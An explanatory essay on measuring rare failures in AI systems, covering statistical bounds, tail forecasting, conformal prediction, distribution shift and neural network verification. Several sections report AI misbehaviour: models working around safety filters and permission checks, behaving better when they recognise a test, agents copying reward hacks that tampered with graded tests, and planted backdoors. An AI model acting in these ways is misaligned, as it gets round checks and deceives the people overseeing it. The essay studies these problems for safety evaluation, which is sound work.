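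Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that proofs and careful design are evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that a system contains no faults of the relevant kind. Suppose the charity's engineers are 90% sure that its database permissions make a leak of bank details impossible, and expect a leak in one conversation in 10,000 if they are wrong. After 10,000 clean tests they can be 96% sure, and after 50,000 they can be 99.9% sure. A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 makes a leak almost certain over a million conversations, whereas a 99.9% chance of perfection keeps the risk of any leak no higher than 0.1% for as long as the system runs unchanged.

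But if the flaw would appear in only one in a million conversations, 50,000 clean tests barely raise the 90%. The 90% also has to be well founded. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarks that expensive analyses supporting very small accident probabilities are often wrong.

Regulators have responded to this in different ways. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s did not allow claims that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so any plant that needed greater reliability had to add separate protection. The aviation standard of the time required no figure and relied on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this in effect demanded a very low failure rate and then certified it by a method that couldn't show it. They thought the reliability anyone can claim depends on the particular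 system and the evidence for it. Others often credit them with a universal numerical limit, but they never proposed one.

### Measuring rare failures in language models

OpenAI now runs tests on a scale that would have been hard to imagine in 1993. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took conversations that users had held with an older model, removed the final answer and had a new model write its own. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in these answers with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations across several models in the GPT‑5 series. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of around ten. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times in a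 billion messages.

To go further without running more tests, researchers need to get more from each test than a pass or a fail. A language model may refuse a harmful request nearly every time and still have a small chance of answering it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when it gave only its most probable answer, but 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each.

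Drawing 10,000 answers per question is slow, so they used importance sampling. They made an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, then sampled answers from the copy. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the copy produces a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the original does so 0.02% of the time. Each occurrence then gets a weight of 0.001, so the weighted average over many samples is about 0.02%, the original model's rate.

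The method gave estimates as accurate as ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure a probability of about one in 10,000. The result is still an estimate, not a sound bound. If the original model has a way of misbehaving that the copy rarely shows, a few hundred samples will probably miss it. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models don't have.

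The risk measured for one question is a poor guide to the risk for similar questions. Angell and colleagues estimated that a harmless-looking rewording raised the chance that the model Phi-4 would answer one demeaning question from about one in 200 billion to one in 700. A useful risk estimate therefore has to cover a whole population of prompts.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates low error rates by applying importance sampling to the questions instead of the answers, concentrating on the kinds of questions a model tends to get wrong. It measured error rates between 0.01% and 0.1% to within about 1% of their value. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, some failed up to 2.4 times as often as others.

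*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often rare behaviour occurs using only a model's answers. The researchers start with random prompts, keep the fraction that produce the worst behaviour, generate variations of those, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, six rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in a million. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. But the prompts are generated by a mathematical procedure that strings tokens together, and the researchers warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

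### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. Their method suits a developer who has tried 1,000 harmful queries, seen no harmful answer, and wants to know whether 100,000 would produce one.

They begin by estimating, for each test query, the probability p that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. They call this the elicitation probability. They then convert it to a score:

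ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and it spreads out the tiny probabilities so that their pattern becomes visible. Next they rank the queries by score and estimate how rare each score is. In a test of m queries, about one query in m + 1 should exceed the highest score, two in m + 1 the second highest, and so on. Write S(ψ) for the fraction of all queries that score above ψ. The theory of extreme values suggests that, for a wide class of distributions, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line among the highest scores:

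log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. To forecast for n queries, they look for the score Q(n) that only one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

−log n = a Q(n) + b, and therefore Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints this last formula with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line above it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives it with a plus sign. The last step turns the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

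As an invented example, suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−3 and the tenth riskiest has one of 10^−5. Going from the one-in-a-hundred query to the one-in-a-thousand query then multiplies the exponent by 0.6, from −5 to −3. If the score follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the exponent by 0.6 again.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Source |
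| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10^−5 | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^−3 | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−1.8, or 1.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.08, or 8.3% | Forecast |

These figures correspond to a of about −4.5 and b of about −15.6 in the formula. The developer has probably seen no harmful answer, but should expect the next 100,000 queries to include one that produces a harmful answer about one in every twelve times it is asked.

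To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual result. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both from before safety training. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an error of 2.4, or a factor of 250. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Forecasting too low is the dangerous kind of error because it gives developers false reassurance. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

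A factor of 50 is a large error when most forecasts are within a factor of ten. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside that range must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. A developer with a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to. The error fell from about 2 with 100 test queries to about 1.3 with 1,000.

In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence because they could calculate it in a single step, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword that indicated harmful content. They left out topics on which any of 100 queries already worked at least half the time, since a developer would not need a forecast for those. The average error on the remaining topics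 was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Angell and colleagues propose replacing the fixed sentence with their estimates, which take less compute. Their forecasts for unseen queries were accurate, but the test was easy because a random split put rewordings of the same questions on both sides of the split.

Jones and colleagues also point out that a deployment can be risky even if no single query is. If each of 100,000 queries has one chance in 100,000 of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

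The forecast's weak point is its straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a kind of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million and makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The ten highest test scores would not reflect them, so the forecast would be too low. This can happen even when test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on eleven language models, using real user prompts that carried a toxicity label and measuring the chance that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

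Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its riskiest scores do fall near the line, while blocking any adjustment that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. This is an unusual case of training a system directly for predictability. The language models involved so far have had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

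Even a good forecast is a weaker kind of claim than a bound from the rule of three, which comes with a confidence level and assumes nothing about how the risk is distributed. The forecast can cover much rarer events because it does assume a particular distribution, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the things still to be added.

### Abstaining with a guarantee

An AI system may not need to answer every question. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding when to hand over a case or give several possible answers instead of one. It guarantees how often the answers include the correct one.

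Suppose the charity's agent sorts emails into five categories and gives each category a probability. The staff label nine emails correctly and give the agent an error score on each, equal to one minus the probability it gave the right category. From lowest to highest, the scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.44, 0.58, 0.70 and 0.91. For 80% coverage, the staff use the eighth score, 0.70, as the cutoff. From then on, the agent lists every category with a score of 0.70 or less, meaning a probability of at least 30%.

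- An email with 85% for "refund" gets the single answer "refund".
- An email with 48% for "legacy" and 37% for "complaint" gets both, and a member of staff chooses.
- An email with no category above 30% gets an empty list, and the agent abstains.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new email is drawn in the same way as the nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. The list includes the right category whenever the new score is in one of the lowest eight places, which has a chance of 8 in 10. The argument works however bad the agent's probabilities are, although a poor agent produces longer lists. It does require exchangeability, meaning that the order of the emails carries no information. A run of related emails after a newspaper story would break that condition.

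The 80% is an average over possible choices of the nine emails, so an unlucky choice can leave the true coverage well below 80%. With 999 emails, the true coverage would usually be within about two and a half percentage points of 80%.

The guarantee also averages over the emails that follow, and more data doesn't change that. An agent with a 90% guarantee could produce lists that are always right for ordinary emails and always wrong for the 10% that concern legacies. The guarantee would hold exactly but be worthless to anyone writing about a will. The charity can calibrate separately on legacy emails if it has enough of them and thinks of doing so, but this still doesn't give a guarantee for each individual email. Without further assumptions, no method can give one from a finite sample unless many of its answers are too broad to be useful.

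When a system abstains by giving a list of categories, that list still counts towards the coverage figure, so the single answers can be wrong more often than the figure suggests. Suppose a system with a 90% guarantee gives single answers for 60% of emails and longer lists for the rest, and the longer lists always contain the right category. All the errors then fall among the single answers, and one in six of those is wrong. A charity that acts on single answers and sends the rest to staff can't apply the 90% figure to the answers it acts on.

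Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) address this problem for language models with *COIN*, a method for answering questions selectively. The model gives one answer per question and withholds it if a measure of its uncertainty is above a threshold. To set the threshold, COIN counts the errors among the answers each candidate threshold would let through on a labelled sample, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. It then chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound stays within the user's limit. If a threshold lets through 400 answers and 8 are wrong, the measured error rate is 2% and the 95% upper bound is about 3.6%. With no errors, the rule of three again gives the bound. The guarantee now covers the answers users receive, but it is still an average over them, and for free text it also depends on who decides which answers are correct.

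These methods suit error rates of a few per cent, where it is practical to collect enough labelled examples, but ruling out rare disasters takes far more. Conformal prediction needs at least nine examples to give a useful guarantee of 90% coverage, because with fewer the rule has to admit every possible answer. To let through no more than one error in a million, it needs 999,999 correctly labelled examples.

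## When real use differs from the test

The rule of three and conformal prediction both assume that test cases are random draws from real use. If they aren't, a bigger test only gives a more precise result for cases that don't represent real use.

### New inputs and new surroundings

Suppose 100 of the charity's 10,000 clean test emails were about legacies. Those 100 tests alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% on that topic. This hardly matters while legacies make up 1% of the charity's emails. But if a campaign about wills raises their share to 30%, failures on legacy emails alone could affect up to 0.9% of all emails, which is 30 times the bound of 3 in 10,000 from the whole test.

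The same arithmetic works for any change in the mix of emails. If no kind of email is more than k times as common in use as in the test, and the agent fails on each kind as often as before, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate under test conditions. Here k is 30. No finite k exists if a kind of email was missing from the test. If 2% of donors write in Welsh and the test contained no Welsh, the charity has to allow for the agent failing on all of their emails.

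Even if donors keep sending the same emails, a change in the tax rules on donations can make last month's correct answer wrong. Using the system can also change what donors ask. Once they find that replies arrive within seconds, they may start emailing questions they used to save for the telephone. Testers cannot sample those emails before launch because donors have not written them yet.

The practical remedy is to keep sampling real use. OpenAI's method of replaying users' conversations covers changes up to the day the conversations were recorded. In a staged release, the developer opens the system to a small group, counts failures and then widens access. Each stage samples current conditions, so the rule of three applies again, but the developer must restart the count after a large change.

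Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, includes results from monitoring the model's use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or started helper agents with the checks switched off. These failures happened in real work, so the evidence doesn't depend on how closely a test resembled real use. But Anthropic's staff use the model differently from the public, and monitoring can miss failures. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 cases in a billion responses.

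### An adversary who picks the input

If one random email in 3,300 makes the charity's agent leak, a fraudster who sends 10,000 random emails has about a 95% chance of success. Real fraudsters do better because they build on emails that partly work. To defend against them, the charity needs to know whether a harmful input exists and how hard it is to find. An average over ordinary donors doesn't measure either. The harmless-looking rewording that Angell and colleagues studied shows how wide the gap between ordinary use and attack can be.

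Agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of such attacks. That is good evidence that the benchmark's attacks work less often than before, but attackers can invent others. Success against one adversary may also be weak evidence of success against another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test the company reports. But without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model in the comparison.

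Developers respond by paying people to attack the system before criminals do. If a team attacks for 500 hours without success, developers can be 95% confident that equally skilled attackers would need at least about 170 hours on average, assuming successes come at a constant rate. A more skilled attacker might need only a few hours. Developers can also leave a safety margin for attacks they haven't found. Anthropic set Fable 5.1's filters to block some harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, and it restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

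### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The term need only mean that the model's behaviour depends on cues in the test, not that the model is conscious.

Suppose an agent always behaves well when it thinks it is being tested, and it thinks so in 90% of the charity's 10,000 test conversations. Only the other 1,000 are evidence about real use, so the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the agent recognises every test, there is no bound, however many tests the charity runs.

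*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked each model questions such as whether a conversation served a real need or measured the model's performance. Because different questions work for different models, they used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. A transcript's score was the share of answers that called it a test. When one transcript of each kind was picked at random, the test had the higher score between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each beat their predecessors.

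These figures measure what models can do when somebody asks them directly, which may be more than they do unprompted. They also depend on the models answering honestly. The transcripts of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

If a model acts the same whether or not it recognises a test, the recognition doesn't affect the result. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, relays Anthropic's latest figures on whether recognition changes behaviour, for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of its behaviour, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected recognition of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts,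 compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The objection is fair, because the same 43% could come from small changes of wording or from large changes in safety.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how models behave when told they are being tested. In one environment that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). Using the 7% to predict Fable 5.2's behaviour without the line would underestimate the rate by a factor of about five. However, peralice did the work in a couple of days, picked the line most likely to have an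 effect, and calls the results very tentative.

Other evidence suggests smaller effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed statements like "this is a test" in the written reasoning of models with public weights. The models' answers changed little or not at all. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9% for such statements by Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation, but a model can recognise a test without writing so, which makes written statements an incomplete measure.

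Anthropic tried to measure the effect of test recognition that Claude Opus 4.6 does not put in writing by suppressing the internal activity associated with it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the company as finding modest increases in some bad behaviour, above all in cooperating with misuse. The audits may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Anthropic also offers a more innocent explanation, that the model spots misuse partly by checking whether it is being tested, in which case it would make the same check with real users.

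It is hard to remove every cue that a model is being tested. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research describes a training run in which mentions of being tested increased even though his team had filtered out every example that contained one. Building tests from real conversations helps, but Li and colleagues found that every model they asked judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use, and that this effect persisted after another model rewrote the last nine messages. The researcher Igor Ivanov says he has made alignment tests that models cannot distinguish from production data.

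Some evaluators have responded by claiming less. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that replaces the score with a claim limited to the conditions tested. Limiting claims in this way seems the honest course for a model like Fable 5.2.

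### Agents that copy one another

Most tests examine one agent at a time, while companies increasingly run agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. Reward hacking means getting a pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or tailoring code to them. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

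Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled to show whether the grading program had accepted it. The results below are for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model Vaid used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| An empty record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
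| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and an honest agent's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, and the same warning | 82% |

The contrast between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of the example. Those teams built up their own records, so a problem that led one agent to cheat may have led the next one to cheat anyway. When Vaid set the contents of the record, including one accepted cheat instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. For two other OpenAI models, the rate rose from 9% to 86% and from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

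Copying undermines a test of single agents because it makes failures depend on one another. Suppose 256 agents share a record, each would cheat unprompted once in 1,000 tasks, and 94% copy any accepted cheat they see. There is a 23% chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round, so on average about 21% of agents cheat in the second. That is over 200 times the rate a tester would find by examining agents alone. Testing whole teams avoids this mistake but yields less evidence per run, since 10,000 agents in teams of 256 make only 39 independent trials. Even if all 39 are clean, cheating could still spread in 7% of teams.

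Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents and showed every agent the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on a second programming problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Vaid studied only programming with a single faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most experiments. It is not known how often a first cheat appears in deployed teams.

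Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see one another's graded work, and that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. When honest agents in the networks posted early warnings, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without them.

### What behaviour alone can settle

Some of these limits would remain even with unlimited testing. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer who knows exactly how an agent behaves in one setting could infer about its choices in another. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world, that this model correctly predicts the effect of every available decision in the original setting, and that the agent always picks the decision with the best expected result. They also assume the observer knows how the agent scores results.

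In one example, a medical agent chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the 40% of patients with healthy blood pressure, A works for everyone and B for half. Now suppose all patients start taking a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. An observer can't be sure the agent will choose A, even though A works better in the patients whose blood pressure was already healthy. The other 60% differ in unknown ways, and the agent may believe that with healthy blood pressure all of them would respond to B and none to A. The agent would then expect A to work for 40% of all patients and B for 80%.

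Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. In this simple case, the agent is certain to avoid B only if

P(A works and pressure is healthy) + P(B fails and pressure is healthy) > 1

Each probability refers to patients in the original setting who receive that treatment. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer cannot rule B out. If blood pressure had been healthy in 90% of patients from the start, with the same success rates among them, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35 and the observer could rule B out. Prediction works when the conditions in the new setting were already common in the old one. If the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can never rule out any decision.

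Nobody has shown that large language models maximise a single known quantity or predict the effects of their actions correctly. These assumptions fit narrower systems better, such as one trained by trial and error to set doses. Relaxing them mostly makes prediction harder. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the agent's probabilities to be off by up to 0.1, A's worst possible lead over B fell from −0.4 to −0.55. If the agent's real aim has no known connection to the measured one, its behaviour in the old setting doesn't rule out any behaviour in the new one. But the theorem limits only what can be inferred from old data. A hospital could try the agent on a few patients who take the second drug, with a doctor approving each choice, to see what it does.

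A trial of that kind helps less if the agent can tell that it is on trial. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a theorem about this problem. He assumes that testers see only behaviour, that they run finitely many tests, and that the possible systems include one that behaves well when a cue correlated with testing is present and differently when it is absent. Such a system and a truly aligned one can then have the same probability of producing any given set of test results, so no way of scoring the results can distinguish them. To show that such systems exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. It complied perfectly when prompts contained an explicit sign of evaluation, and diverged when the same intent was only implicit.

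This is partly an old point about induction: finitely many observations always fit more than one rule. The cue is a further reason why more tests of the same kind may not help. The assumption that evaluators see only behaviour is realistic, since outside evaluators usually do. The assumption that models recognise tests perfectly is less realistic, given the 76% to 89% that Li and colleagues measured. If a model mistook 5% of 10,000 tests for real use and misbehaved in 1% of those, the testers would see about five failures. A model that misbehaved only when it was certain of being in real use could still pass. The theorem proves that such a model can have a clean record, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Santos-Grueiro himself says that tests remain useful for finding faults and measuring compliance under stated conditions.

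He concludes that testers need information besides behaviour, such as a model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an encouraging experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting the model's internal activity made it behave during a test as it did with real users. However, the researchers knew what they had trained into the model, which an auditor of a commercial model would not. Reading a model's written reasoning is easier but may become less informative. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

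Deliberate sabotage is the hardest case. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how a dishonest supplier could train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, and plant a fault that only the supplier can trigger. The method uses digital signatures, codes that anybody can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce, so finding an input that triggers the fault is as hard as forging a signature. If forgery is computationally infeasible, a buyer who can only run the model will never find the fault by testing. The supplier could make the model fail at will even if the buyer's estimate of its average failure rate were perfectly accurate.

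This result covers any classifier but assumes that the buyer cannot look inside it. A stronger result allows the buyer to inspect the weights and the training data, but its proof covers only particular learning methods built on random features, which are much simpler than the training of a large language model. Both results assume a malicious supplier, so they don't suggest that such faults arise by accident. They matter most to an organisation that buys a model or hires somebody else to train it. That organisation may be able to remove planted faults without detecting them first, using a method that Goldwasser and other colleagues published in 2025, cited in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026).

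## Proofs about a neural network

A network's weights, the values that training adjusts, define an exact formula, so anyone who has them can try to prove things about the network as well as run it. Given a network f, a set S of inputs and a property P, the verification task is usually to prove that f(x) has property P for every x in S, or to find an x in S for which it doesn't. For example, S might contain every image that differs from a particular photograph by at most one step of brightness per pixel, and P might be that the network still answers "stop sign".

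### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, which both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and computes:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
- y = h2 − 2h1

ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero. The property to prove is that y is always above 0. A test with inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 gives y = 0.5, which satisfies the property, but there are infinitely many other inputs.

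Interval arithmetic, the proof method that needs the least computation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.2. The sum x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does h2. The lowest y these ranges allow is 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1, and the highest is 0.7. The bound [−0.1, 0.7] is sound, but it does not rule out a negative y.

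The bound is loose because it combines two worst cases that can't happen together. h2 falls to 0.3 only when both inputs are 0.4, and then h1 is 0, not 0.2. Interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons depend on the same inputs.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the error. If x1 is no greater than x2, h1 is 0 and y = x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.3. If x1 is greater, h1 is x1 − x2 and y = 3x2 − x1 − 0.5, which has a minimum of 0.1 at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4. These cases cover every input, so y never falls below 0.1 and the property holds. The same point would be a counterexample to the stronger property that y stays above 0.2.

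It is also possible to avoid the split by putting a straight line above the kink in ReLU. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never more than 0.5z + 0.1. Using this limit for h1 gives

y ≥ (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − (x1 − x2) − 0.2 = 2x2 − 0.7 ≥ 0.1

This works because x1 and x2 stay in the formula until the end, where x1 cancels out. A straight line isn't always enough to prove a true property. Suppose the last step of the network were y = h2 − 0.5h1 and the property were that y stays above 0.28. The true minimum is 0.3, but the straight line gives only a lower bound of 0.25.

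| Method | Lower bound on h2 − 2h1 | Lower bound on h2 − 0.5h1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Straight line above ReLU | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Split on the sign of x1 − x2 | 0.1 (exact) | 0.3 (exact) |

### Branch and bound

Verifiers for real networks combine bounding with splitting, a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier first computes a bound that takes little compute. If the bound proves the property, the verifier stops. Otherwise, it searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative and treats the two cases as separate problems. Each split removes one kink, so the bounds tighten. Once the sign of every neuron's input is settled, the network is a linear formula and its exact minimum is easy to find.

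For ReLU networks this procedure is complete, meaning that, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval arithmetic alone is sound but incomplete, because it may end without an answer.

Verification is difficult because there can be so many cases to check. In the worked network only h1 needs a split, because x1 + x2 − 0.5 is positive for every allowed input. A network with k uncertain neurons can have 2^k combinations of signs, which for 300 neurons is about 10^90. Good bounds let a verifier discard most of these combinations without checking each one, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a fast method for every network would also give fast methods for a huge family of puzzles and scheduling tasks for which none is known. *The Misery of Mechanistic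 Interpretability* (2026) gives this hardness as the reason verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

Planted backdoors show that the worst case can matter. If a backdoor is hidden behind a digital signature, a complete verifier would eventually find an input that triggers it, but this would be as hard as forging the signature.

### What verifiers settled in 2026

An annual competition is the best measure of what these methods can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Some of its results are below.

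| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Paraphrases keep the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice is suitable throughout a range of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to an image keep its label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
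| Road-sign classifier | 0.9–1.8 million | The same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | The same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | The same, sometimes for only a few pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN settled all of the VGGNet16 cases and only 62% of the transformer cases. Some of the VGGNet16 problems let only one pixel change, which leaves few neurons uncertain. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder partly because they multiply varying quantities together as well as adding them. The transformer benchmark also excludes cases that a simple method could prove, so the 62% isn't a success rate for ordinary images.

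Those vision transformers have two or three layers and label only about 60% of images correctly. A language model with a trillion parameters would be more than 13 million times larger than these and about 7,000 times larger than VGGNet16. It would also have many more layers. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) explains that approximation errors build up from layer to layer in a transformer until the bounds are too loose to be informative. The competition therefore offers no evidence that present verifiers could prove even a simple property of a frontier model over a useful set of inputs.

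Progress from year to year is hard to judge. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a main track of 16 benchmarks and 8 teams, while the 2026 track had 24 benchmarks, so the totals aren't comparable. But one 2026 entry, Vibecheck, suggests that the tools may improve faster from now on. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, had Anthropic's Claude Code write most of it over two months, and it came second, with 3,108 problems settled and no wrong answers on record.

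A verifier's proof also depends on the verifier's own code being correct. Five of the 13 tools gave at least ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers can catch a false proof only when another tool produces a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than any competitor, but the benchmark's designers had removed the cases where they could find a counterexample, so the scores can't be used to tell whether ACT was right. Rounding can also make a proof unreliable. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers when they run the network, so a result very close to the limit can change with the software. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program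 can check.

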